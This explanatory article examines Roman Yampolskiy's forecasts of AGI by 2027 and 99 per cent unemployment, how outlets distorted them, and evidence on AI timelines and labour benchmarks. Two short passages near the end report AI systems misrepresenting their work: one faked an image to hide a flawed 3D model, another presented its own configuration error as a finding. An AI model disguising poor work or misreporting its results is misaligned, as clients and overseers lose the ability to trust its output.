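# Roman Yampolskiy's predictions of AGI by 2027 and 99 per cent unemployment

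## What Yampolskiy predicted on The Diary of a CEO

Roman Yampolskiy is a Latvian-born computer scientist at the University of Louisville who argues that people will not be able to control AI once it is much smarter than they are. On 4 September 2025 the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* released an interview in which he told its host, Steven Bartlett, that human-level AI would probably arrive by 2027. He then described a world with 99 per cent unemployment and seemed to put it about five years away. News sites in Britain, the United States and India reported the figure within days. Most of them left out his next point, that the technology might exist for a long time before employers used it.

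Yampolskiy came to AI from computer security. His doctoral thesis was on detecting intruders in computer systems, and he founded a cybersecurity laboratory at Louisville. He told Bartlett that he started about fifteen years earlier with poker bots, programs that play online poker. They kept getting better, and he wondered what would happen if all other software did too. For at least five years he believed that safe AI was achievable. He now thinks it isn't, because each part of the problem led to ten more, and he calls these problems impossible to solve.

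Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the work a human can do in all or nearly all domains. Superintelligence is AI that is better than every human in every domain. Yampolskiy's working test of AGI is the "drop-in employee", an AI that an employer can add to a workplace to do a person's job.

He uses the first of these loosely. In the interview he says you could argue that "we have a weak version of AGI" already, since current systems can learn, work in hundreds of domains and beat people in many of them. He says a scientist from twenty years ago would take them for real AGI. His forecast for 2027 therefore has to concern something stronger than what he thinks already exists, namely the drop-in employee.

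Sozai's *The AI Safety Expert* is a machine transcript of the YouTube version of the interview. It labels both speakers the same way, omits the noun after "drop-in", and at one point renders "light cone" as "Litecoin", so it is safer to check any disputed line against the recording before quoting it.

### The three dates

Bartlett asked Yampolskiy about several years in turn. For 2027, Yampolskiy said that we are "probably looking at AGI", attributing the date to prediction markets and the heads of the leading AI companies. Prices in a prediction market serve as probabilities, but Yampolskiy also uses the term for forecasting sites such as Metaculus, where people forecast without trading. Near the start of the conversation, he had cited the same sources for a slightly wider range, "two, three years".

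Yampolskiy takes the 2027 date from others, but he adds his own argument that the gap between AI and the best humans is closing fast. He uses mathematics as his example. Three years before the interview, he says, language models had trouble multiplying three-digit numbers, and by the time of the interview they were winning olympiads and helping with proofs. He expects similar progress in science and engineering. He also thinks that superintelligence will follow AGI "almost immediately", as a side effect.

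For 2030, Yampolskiy predicted humanoid robots with enough dexterity "to compete with humans in all domains, including plumbers". Bartlett said that plumbing had felt like the last bastion of human employment. Yampolskiy thought the robots mattered less than intelligence. He said an AI can already hire people over the internet to do physical work and pay them in Bitcoin, so giving it a body would not be a huge change. He gave the 99 per cent unemployment figure earlier, when discussing 2027, and included no such figure in his answer about 2030.

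For 2045, Yampolskiy cited the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who gives that year for the singularity, the point at which AI does the research and progress becomes too fast for people to follow. Yampolskiy illustrated the idea with new iPhones coming out every six months, then every month, then every day, until nobody knows what the current one can do. He didn't argue for the year itself, which is best attributed to Kurzweil. The date also fits badly with the rest of what Yampolskiy said. If AGI comes in 2027 and superintelligence follows almost immediately, it is hard to see what would delay the singularity for another eighteen years.

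Yampolskiy also made a smaller prediction that hardly anyone reported. The fashionable skill in September 2025 was designing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and he said this would be gone in a year or two. He said that advice to retrain had already gone from "learn to code" to "become a prompt engineer" (someone who writes instructions for AI systems), and that AI had overtaken both. He used the words "I guarantee you" for the prediction about agents, which is firmer language than he used for any of the three big dates.

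### The 99 per cent passage

Yampolskiy predicted 99% unemployment when Bartlett asked how AGI would change the world. He said a drop-in employee would provide free labour, physical and cognitive, worth trillions of dollars. If a $20 subscription or a free model can do what an employee does, he said, "it makes no sense to hire humans for most jobs". Work on computers would go first. Humanoid robots were "maybe 5 years behind", so machines could take over manual work five years later. He said the world would see unprecedented unemployment, and in the line that made headlines, he added that he was "not talking about 10% unemployment, which is scary, but 99%". The only jobs left would be those where the customer, for whatever reason, prefers a human.

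"But anything else can be fully automated," he went on, then added, unprompted, "It doesn't mean it will be automated in practice." He said technology often exists without anyone deploying it, and gave the example of the videophone, which engineers had in the 1970s but nobody owned until the iPhone. "So we may have a lot more time with jobs," he concluded, though he expected the "capability to replace most humans in most occupations" to come very quickly.

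Yampolskiy said all of this in little more than a minute, and the two halves are in tension. If a company could replace its accountants but hasn't, those accountants still have jobs and don't count as unemployed. If we take the qualification seriously, Yampolskiy gave dates for capability (what AI could do if employers used it) but not for deployment (what employers actually use it for). I think this is the fairest reading of the whole passage, but others are possible.

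Yampolskiy did say "unemployment", and he had just given employers a reason to move fast, which was that the machine would cost next to nothing. But Bartlett heard the qualification, and when he asked a few minutes later which jobs would remain, he described AGI as potentially here by 2027 "whether it's deployed or not".

Yampolskiy presumably meant that 99 per cent of jobs would disappear, not that the unemployment rate, as statisticians define it, would reach 99 per cent. That rate is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job, and it leaves out people who have stopped looking. It could reach 99 per cent only if nearly everyone kept looking for jobs that no longer existed.

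More than an hour later he returned to the subject, and these remarks are hard to square with his prediction of a collapse within five years. Bartlett offered him an imaginary button that would shut down every AI company. Yampolskiy said he would press it if he could keep narrow AI, the kind that does one task. Bartlett took this to mean stopping AGI and superintelligence, but Yampolskiy corrected him, saying "We have AGI." He said the systems of the day were good for almost everything and that 99 per cent of their economic potential was still unused. Existing models could replace 60 per cent of jobs, he said, but "we've not done that". If that figure is anywhere near right, employers were already not using most of the automation available to them, which fits the earlier point about the videophone.

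Bartlett then asked whether unemployment would only go up from here. Yampolskiy said that it fluctuates with wars and economic cycles, but that automation leaves fewer people qualified for the jobs that remain. Bartlett asked whether a graph of the next twenty years would show unemployment gradually rising, and Yampolskiy replied, "I think so." Bartlett chose the word "gradually", but Yampolskiy did not object to it. A gradual rise over twenty years is a very different forecast from 99 per cent unemployment in five years.

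### 2030 or 2032

Even the date for physical work is less clear than the headlines suggest, because Yampolskiy's "5 years behind" has no stated starting point. If he meant five years after the AI that takes over computer work, and that AI arrives in 2027, robots would arrive in 2032. If he was counting from the day of the interview, they would arrive in 2030.

His own words favour 2030. He followed "5 years behind" directly with "in 5 years", and when Bartlett later asked about 2030, he mentioned robots first. The two phrases are also consistent if he meant that robots were five years behind the software of 2025, which he already regarded as a weak sort of AGI. Still, anyone who scores the forecast in late 2030 and finds no robot plumbers will probably be told that he meant 2032. Both dates are for when robots could do the work, and the videophone qualification still applies.

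### The trailer and the title

The podcast's producers began simplifying Yampolskiy's prediction before any journalist did. The episode opens with a trailer of spliced clips, in which he seems to say that in two years the capability to replace most humans will come very quickly, "and then in 5 years" we are looking at 99 per cent unemployment. In the full conversation, the line about capability comes after the 99 per cent figure, at the end of his qualification. The trailer puts that line first and leaves out his remarks about videophones and having more time with jobs. A viewer who watched only the first minute would think he had predicted mass unemployment by a specific date.

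The episode's listing, The Diary Of CEO's *Roman Yampolskiy* (2025), goes further. It is titled "These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030", and its description says that AI "will take 99% of jobs". Yampolskiy names only one category of remaining work, jobs for customers who want a human, and never lists five jobs. For example, a rich person might keep a human accountant out of habit, as he supposes Warren Buffett would, and some Americans pay more for goods handmade in the US than for goods mass-produced in China. He calls this a "tiny subset" of the market and "almost a fetish".

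### What the press made of it

*AI expert reveals the only jobs that will still exist in 2030* (Nair, 2025), published on the British site LADbible on the evening of the release, was one of the earliest reports and one of the more complete. Nair wrote that Yampolskiy had claimed AI would take 99 per cent of jobs in five years, which is close to the podcast's own description. But in the last paragraphs Nair explained that the existence of a technology doesn't mean anyone will implement it, and included the videophone example.

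Other reports presented what Yampolskiy had called possible as expected. Shibu (2025) wrote in *AI Could Cause 99% of All Workers to Be Unemployed*, in the American business magazine Entrepreneur, that AGI would arrive by 2027, "leading to a labor market collapse three years later". Yampolskiy's answer mentions neither a collapse nor a three-year interval; the interval is the difference between 2027 and 2030. Shibu kept the words "very quickly" from the end of the qualification, to describe how fast AI would gain the capacity to take over other occupations, but left out the sentences before them. Two days later, *AI To Eliminate 99% Of Jobs By 2030, Warns Top Expert* (2025), by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, also described a collapse three years after AGI and left out the whole qualification.

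The cut is easiest to see in Fortune. In *AI expert says it's 'not a question' that AI will take over*, Burleigh (2025) quoted the 99 per cent passage at length but stopped at "anything else can be fully automated". In the next sentence of the interview, Yampolskiy said it may not happen in practice. Burleigh also presented the 60 to 80 free hours a week as an upside, although Yampolskiy had raised them as a problem, asking what people would do for meaning without work. The quotation in Windows Central's *AI expert Roman Yampolskiy warns of 99% job loss by 2030* is closer to the trailer than to the conversation, because it attaches "in five years" directly to the unemployment figure and also omits the qualification.

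The five jobs, meanwhile, still needed a list. Harker (2025), in *Expert warns 'only five jobs' will remain unaffected by AI by 2030*, supplied one on LADbible a month after the interview, by gathering remarks from different parts of it:

- **Work for people who want the human touch.** This is the accountant.
- **Handmade goods.** This is the "fetish" remark.
- **Jobs that draw on human experience, such as counselling.** Yampolskiy had said that you know better than anyone what it's like to be you. He then doubted that anyone would pay for the knowledge: "Maybe not, not a big market."
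- **Regulating AI.** The supporting quotation is "we're trying to get more time". Yampolskiy was talking about delaying superintelligence, and had just said that he didn't think policing its development was feasible in the long run.
- **Explaining AI to everyone else.** Harker gives no quotation for this. It sits oddly beside Yampolskiy's guarantee that designing AI agents for practical uses would be gone within a year or two.

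The first two are fair summaries, though they are one category. Harker constructed the other three, and later reports attributed them to Yampolskiy. According to Northeast Herald, an Indian site whose undated report was online by May 2026, he "outlined a narrow set of exceptions" when pressed. The report's heading mentions five types of job, but only four are listed under it, all from Harker's list. The human accountant appears earlier in the report.

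The same report quotes words that Yampolskiy seems never to have said. The day after the interview, Nair's *AI expert issues worrying prediction for 2045 after revealing the only jobs* (2025) had presented the singularity date as Yampolskiy's own claim, without mentioning Kurzweil, and had added in the reporter's own words that "we might already be there". The Northeast Herald put that comment in quotation marks, followed by "he said". The page's URL also dates the job losses to 2027, the year Yampolskiy had given for AGI, but its text says only that the effects on employment would come soon after.

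Another report from 2026, IBTimes UK's *He Coined the Term 'AI Safety'*, shifted the predicted date. Its headline says that "your job has five years left", and the text repeats "within the next five years". The remark dates from September 2025, but the article mentions a speech from January 2026, so a reader would count to 2031 or so. Even so, this is one of the few reports to get the main point right. It tells readers that the warning concerns capability and sets no fixed deadline. It also includes the qualification, credited to the television station KRON4 though the words are nearly those of the podcast.

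## His forecasts before and after the interview

Yampolskiy has predicted the end of all jobs since about 2016, but he seems to have started giving dates for AGI much later. His earliest known date is from June 2024, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI might be two years away. In September 2025 he gave Bartlett the year 2027, which was again about two years away. He gave several more answers over the following year, most of which put AGI no more than about two years away.

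### Before 2024

The oldest statement is in *Roman Yampolskiy Discusses AI, Killer Robots, and the Age of the Machine*, an interview by Araya on the science site Futurism. The page has no date, but it lists a 2016 book among Araya's latest. Yampolskiy said that "all jobs will be automated" eventually, once AI reaches human performance, but he gave no year. He said he was "not too worried about the automation of labor", but he worried about the next step, when machines that had matched human performance would very quickly improve themselves far beyond it.

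He still considers extinction a greater danger than unemployment. In 2026 he called a world of fully automated work "one of the best outcomes", because people would still be alive. His remarks about jobs are usually asides in conversations about extinction, which may be why he words them so loosely.

In Daily Philosophy's *Roman Yampolskiy on the dangers of AI*, an undated but apparently early interview, Yampolskiy said that plumbers had some of the hardest jobs to automate in the short term, because every pipe is different, while accountants' jobs were easy to automate. He said AI would automate all jobs in the long term if it became truly human-level. By September 2025, he expected robots to compete with plumbers by 2030.

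In March 2021, Yampolskiy spent the first part of a long conversation on Clearer Thinking, *Superintelligence and Consciousness*, discussing whether anyone could control superintelligence rather than when it would arrive. He published books and papers throughout these years and may well have named a date in one of them, so June 2024 is only a provisional starting point.

### The dated forecasts

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asked whether AGI was years, decades or centuries away. Yampolskiy began by saying "I don't know for sure," then said that prediction markets were giving 2026 and that he had heard the same from the heads of Anthropic and DeepMind, two leading AI companies. "So maybe we're two years away," he concluded.

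He had brought up jobs earlier in the conversation, while talking about people losing their sense of purpose. "We're not losing 10% of jobs. We're losing all jobs," he said. He gave no year for this, but said it would transform society within one generation, too quickly for people to work out a new way of living. Fifteen months later, on The Diary of a CEO, he made the same contrast with 10 per cent, but said 99 per cent instead of "all".

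Two other interviews from around that time are mostly about extinction. When the host of Info-Tech Research Group's podcast asked whether he really put the risk at 99.99 per cent over the next hundred years, Yampolskiy told him to keep adding nines. *AI Risk Expert* (2026), a January blog post, summarises the other, a podcast interview with Jack Neel that has "By 2027, We LOSE Control" in its title. Podcasters write their own titles, so, as with the five jobs, this one may not be Yampolskiy's forecast.

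On the British podcast Triggernometry in April 2026, host Konstantin Kisin told Yampolskiy that a prediction market (probably Kalshi, which the transcript spells "Cauchy") put the chance of OpenAI reaching AGI by 2030 at just over 52 per cent. Yampolskiy called 2030 "somewhat conservative" and said "it's pretty sure it could be a year or two" (Triggernometry, 2026). He described the drop-in employee as someone you add to Slack, the workplace chat program, who starts helping within weeks. He said jobs done on a computer could go as soon as that exists, and physical labour would take "another 3 years". He said of his unemployment forecast that "almost everything will be 100% gone, but few things will remain", and gave sex work as his main example of what would remain.

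Nate Hagens recorded the most recent interview, for The Great Simplification, on 1 September 2026. When Hagens asked for the odds that someone would build general superintelligence, Yampolskiy didn't give any. He said the leading labs were starting on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. He said they already had the equivalent of a junior researcher, able to write code and run experiments, and he thought they would "get there probably next year".

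Hagens later asked whether superintelligence could arrive in 2027. Yampolskiy said self-improvement could start around then, but he didn't know how long it would take "to fully blow up". A year earlier he had told Bartlett that superintelligence would follow AGI almost immediately, so this looks like a retreat, though he may just have been more careful. He also said human-level agents could automate any cognitive job "and eventually all physical labor", but gave no date for either.

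### The Closer To Truth figures

The figures that conflict most with the 99 per cent come from Closer To Truth, an interview series on science and philosophy. According to a summary of a June 2026 interview, Yampolskiy predicted AGI and superintelligence by 2028, and said that about half of today's jobs would be redundant within ten years and nearly all within fifty. On that schedule, about half of today's jobs would still exist in 2036, and some would last until the 2070s.

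This is a summary, not a transcript, so his exact words are uncertain. The series had also released a longer conversation in April, Closer To Truth's *Roman Yampolskiy on How Dangerous Is Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Summify's *How Dangerous Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a machine summary of that conversation, contains none of these figures. The only date it gives is for when AI can do the work of a top AI researcher and begin to improve itself, potentially "within a year or two according to industry leaders".

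If the June figures are right, they contradict the 99 per cent prediction, assuming he meant that 99 per cent of people would actually be out of work by about 2030. Nobody can consistently expect that and also expect half of today's jobs to last until 2036.

The ten- and fifty-year figures make sense only as a forecast of what employers will actually do, not of what AI will be capable of. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, it can do every computer job that year, and robots would presumably not need another 48 years to catch up. The 99 per cent is consistent with these figures only if it describes what AI could do. The videophone example supports this reading. And if existing models could already replace 60 per cent of jobs, as he told Bartlett, employers who had replaced half of all jobs by 2036 would still have replaced fewer than the AI of 2025 could.

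On this reading, fifty years is hard to reconcile with what he told Fridman about a fast change within one generation. It also assumes that people will still be alive and making hiring decisions decades after superintelligence arrives, which he thinks is close to impossible. The interviewer may have asked him to set extinction aside, or may have suggested the numbers, as Bartlett suggested the word "gradually". Without his exact words, the June figures are weak support for the capability reading, which rests mainly on what he said to Bartlett.

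### The record in one table

The last column counts from each statement to the middle of the year he named, except where he gave the distance himself.

| Statement | AGI date given | Whose forecast he says it is | What he says of jobs | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2016, Araya | None | – | All automated eventually | – |
| Undated, Daily Philosophy | None | – | All in the long term; plumbers among the hardest | – |
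| June 2024, Lex Fridman Podcast | 2026 | Prediction markets; heads of Anthropic and DeepMind | All lost, "not 10%" | 2 |
| September 2025, The Diary of a CEO | 2027 | Prediction markets; heads of AI companies | 99 per cent unemployment; robots about five years behind | 1.8 |
| April 2026, Triggernometry | 2027 or 2028 | Nobody else's | Nearly all; physical work three years after computer work | 1 to 2 |
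| June 2026, Closer To Truth (summary only) | 2028, with superintelligence | Not clear | Half redundant in ten years, nearly all in fifty | 2 |
| September 2026, The Great Simplification | 2027, for the start of self-improvement | His own, from what labs report | All cognitive jobs, eventually all physical ones; no date | 0.8 |

### Does the date keep receding?

Between June 2024 and June 2026, Yampolskiy's predicted date for AGI moved from 2026 to 2028, so it stayed two years away. In September 2026 he returned to 2027, but as the date for the start of self-improvement, which is not quite the same event.

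His date for the automation of physical work has been steadier. In 2025 he expected capable robots by 2030, or by 2032 if "5 years behind" is counted from 2027. In April 2026 he expected AGI in a year or two and capable robots three years after that, which gives 2030 or 2031. His AGI date may have moved later, but he shortened the gap between AGI and robots by about as much.

The obvious criticism is that a forecast which is always two years away can never fail. Forecasts of this kind have a bad reputation even among people who make them. In Emerj's *When Will We Reach the Singularity?*, the AI entrepreneur Louis Rosenberg says that they usually slip as the limits of a technology become clear. (Rosenberg thought AI was an exception, and had moved his own date forward from about 2050 to possibly 2030.)

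The company heads whom Yampolskiy cites have also made forecasts that did not come true on time. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists three forecasts for 2025 that had not come true by mid-January 2026. Elon Musk had expected chatbots smarter than humans, Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected fully autonomous AI workers, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to write 90 per cent of all code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so Amodei seems to have been wrong mainly about the timing.

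In 2024 and 2025 Yampolskiy named his sources before giving a date, so his defenders can fairly say that he was passing on other people's forecasts and changed his date when those forecasts changed. But in April 2026 the short date was at least partly his own. Kisin gave him a market figure that made 2030 roughly an even bet, and he answered with a much earlier date. Later in the conversation he granted the markets' four years, but only to argue that four years was still too little time. By his own account, then, the markets' forecast had gone from two years away to four, while he still said a year or two. The comparison is rough, because Kisin's market was about OpenAI alone.

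Yampolskiy still bears some responsibility for a date he borrowed. He chose which forecasts to repeat, and some came from people raising money to build AGI.

A forecast date can slip even when the method is sound, however. Suppose someone in June 2024 gave AGI an even chance of arriving within two years, and the same chance in each two-year period after that if it still hadn't arrived. After two years without AGI, this person could reasonably say "two years" again. But the chance of ten years without it would be only one in 32, and by then it would be time to drop the method. Yampolskiy's record of dates covers a little over two years, which is still too short to tell a bad method from bad luck.

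### Why he is hard to score

Even this simple test needs a probability, and Yampolskiy hardly ever gives one for AGI. Instead, he says "maybe", "probably" and "could be". His statement "It's pretty sure it could be a year or two" is true as long as AGI in 2028 is possible, though it sounds more confident than that.

Yampolskiy does not always mean his percentages literally. When Hagens asked whether he had changed his 99 per cent odds of human extinction, he replied that the figure "just represents the impossibility" of building a superintelligence that people control. He compared the question to being asked the odds of building a perpetual motion machine, where the answer is just zero. He said the nines don't correspond to anything measurable. His 99 per cent for jobs probably also just means nearly everyone. He spoke of "all jobs" in 2024 and "almost everything" in April 2026, and nothing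 he has said suggests that he calculated the figure he gave in between.

His definition of AGI is also unclear. He told Fridman that, averaged over common human tasks, AI was already smarter than the average person, and "under that definition we have it". He said much the same to Bartlett about a weak version of AGI. But minutes later in the Fridman interview, he said a truly general intelligence should be able to do things no human can, such as learning to speak dog. So AI met one of his definitions in 2024 but might not meet the other even after taking every human job.

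The choice of definition already matters for the 2026 date he passed on to Fridman, since the year ends in less than a month. On the weaker definition, AGI arrived before then. On the stronger one, he appears to think it has not arrived, since he told Hagens in September 2026 that "we are so close to human level". Besides "next year", he also recalled in that interview telling a climate conference that the danger from AI was "two, three years" off, the same range he had given Bartlett a year before.

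Yampolskiy doesn't appear to have made a public bet on AGI or registered a forecast with a probability and a deadline. A bet is awkward for someone with his views, because he expects to have little use for money if he wins. Someone who expects AGI could instead borrow money now and repay a larger sum if AGI hasn't arrived by the agreed date, but the lender would have to trust them to repay it years later.

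Yampolskiy told Hagens that he has a seventeen-year-old who is about to start college, and that he has "no idea what makes sense ten years from now". His advice is to consider starting a company instead of taking a degree just to get a job. His view of the job market in 2036 is bleak, but he doesn't sound certain that there won't be one.

The drop-in employee is still the best test he has offered, because an employer can try it. If he meant what he told Bartlett, by the end of 2027 a company should be able to add an AI to its Slack and have it doing an ordinary office worker's whole job within weeks. His answer on Triggernometry puts the deadline at about April 2028.

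## Whether AGI will arrive by 2027

Yampolskiy's case for AGI by 2027 starts with scaling. He told Bartlett that developers know how to make AI more capable by adding computing power and data, and that this keeps working. If he is right, they can reach AGI with bigger computers and a few more years, without any new idea. As evidence of the speed, he cites how AI went from failing at multiplication to winning olympiads in three years. An AI that improved as much at office work would easily qualify as a drop-in employee.

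The argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to office work. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can have a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reward it for right answers. This method, reinforcement learning, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses what to work on next. Progress in mathematics therefore shows how fast AI improves where training is easiest, and much of the disagreement about 2027 is over how far those gains carry over to other work.

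### The forecasts he borrowed

Metaculus had two main questions about AGI in September 2025. The easier one required a single system to pass a fairly modest Turing test, solve sentence-comprehension puzzles, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play. The harder one required a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with expert questioners, score highly on academic and programming problems, and robotically assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Forecasters' median date was in the late 2020s for the easier question and the early 2030s for the harder one. Yampolskiy's date of 2027 was close to the median for the easier question, but meeting its criteria would not show that a system could do people's jobs.

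The betting price that Kisin read to him in April 2026 did not support his prediction either. Traders saw an almost even chance that OpenAI would miss a date three years later than his.

The heads of the AI companies disagreed about the timeline, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had the shortest. He prefers the term "powerful AI", which roughly means a system that can work on its own and matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields. In March 2025 his company told the White House that it expected such a system in late 2026 or early 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in January 2025 that AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected it in five to ten years. He thought that current systems were too inconsistent, since they were brilliant at some hard problems but bad at some easy ones, and that AGI might need another breakthrough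 or two.

Researchers as a group were even more cautious. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, and the combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. That survey was nearly two years old when Yampolskiy spoke, and many researchers had probably shifted to earlier dates by then.

Yampolskiy presented the early end of the range as the consensus, but 2027 was a fair summary only of Amodei's view.

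A common objection is that the heads of AI companies gain from short timelines, because investors pay more for a company that is about to build AGI. This is a good reason to discount what they say, but the incentive can't explain every forecast. Hassabis also runs a leading lab, and his range started about three years after Yampolskiy's date. Some people without an AI company to promote also had short timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In an interview with Rodriguez, recorded five days after Yampolskiy's was released, he argued that AGI could arrive by 2029.

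### How the AI 2027 group revised its dates

Kokotajlo's group is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding and then improves itself to superintelligence, all within 2027. The title made the date famous, but even then some of the authors expected this to take longer. Eli Lifland's median estimate for when a superhuman coder would arrive was 2030.

They first moved their forecast later. Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that they now expected autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what had happened and found progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the takeoff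 they had placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

After that the dates moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his forecast by a similar amount. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

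Their August update changed the dates only slightly but improved the method. The group had been forecasting from the length of the coding tasks that AI could finish, and nobody knew what length would amount to full automation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to use "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's engineers. In the simplest version, the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

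- Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20.
- The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives roughly May 2028.

The date depends heavily on guesses about the starting uplift and the doubling time. A study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of Kokotajlo's 2 moves the date to about May 2029. Keeping the 2 but using a doubling time of three and a half months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, moves it to November 2027.

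The biggest change came in November, after METR published an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The forecasters worked out that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the original scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced that all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

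This is the best support for Yampolskiy's date from anyone who shows their working, but it rests largely on one estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 with other labs' models included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check most of the rest, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

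The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives more weight to the fact that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. He writes that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, which matches what Yampolskiy told Hagens in September. But his forecast is about AI research, and an AI that outperforms every machine-learning researcher might not be able to do an office manager's job.

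### The case for later dates

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasts of this kind exaggerate what AI can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such forecasts with data OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. He measured the length of task, in human working time, at which AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave a length 33 times that in OpenAI's data and 41 times that in Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario was out by a factor of more than 100 in both cases, and Naam found that the gap was growing.

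He calls the real capabilities "impressive but also dramatically inferior" to the projected ones, and attributes the difference to the messiness of real work. The internal figures in his comparison could understate what an AI can do alone, because staff may give it short tasks out of habit or to check each step. But habit seems unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap.

METR's own tests from late November give the sceptics some support. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's set. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reported that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long doubted short timelines, told MIT Technology Review he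 wasn't surprised. Designing good experiments is a large part of research, so these failures are also evidence against a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

### What AI can do by December 2026

The scaling half of Yampolskiy's argument has held up very well. AI has now proved major open conjectures in mathematics, which are far harder than olympiad problems. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours.

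AI has improved at software nearly as fast. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The record then was about five hours. A model released within weeks reached about twelve, and in March Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The twelve-hour estimate was rough, with a plausible range of about 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. AI now often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

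But a drop-in employee has to do more than software work. The best-known test of other paid work is the Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. It has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work. A typical project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI. The AI gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

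*Remote Labor Index* published the first results in October 2025, a month after Yampolskiy's interview, and the best AI scored 2.5 per cent. By July 2026 the record was 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, according to an Anthropic figure quoted in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). The best score has doubled about every three months.

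The July results also show why it's risky to use the software trend to predict when AGI will arrive. Doing so relies on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern on the freelance projects. Models finished in minutes some work that would take a person hours, but failed at some tasks that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music. They also sometimes disguised poor work. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 produced a misshapen 3D model of a bathroom, then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it.

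Freelance projects come with a clear brief, but ordinary employees have to work out what their colleagues want. The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do this by giving them its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the two best models met 65 per cent of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, for instance, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could write, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models.

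Epoch had to drop one task, making basic charts, because AI could now usually do it in one try. Jobs may well be automated this way, one task at a time, with a person still needed until the last few tasks are automated.

### Could existing models replace 60 per cent of jobs?

The freelance results, in which the best AI matched a professional on only one project in forty, are hard to reconcile with Yampolskiy's claim that the models of September 2025 could already do the whole job of three workers in five.

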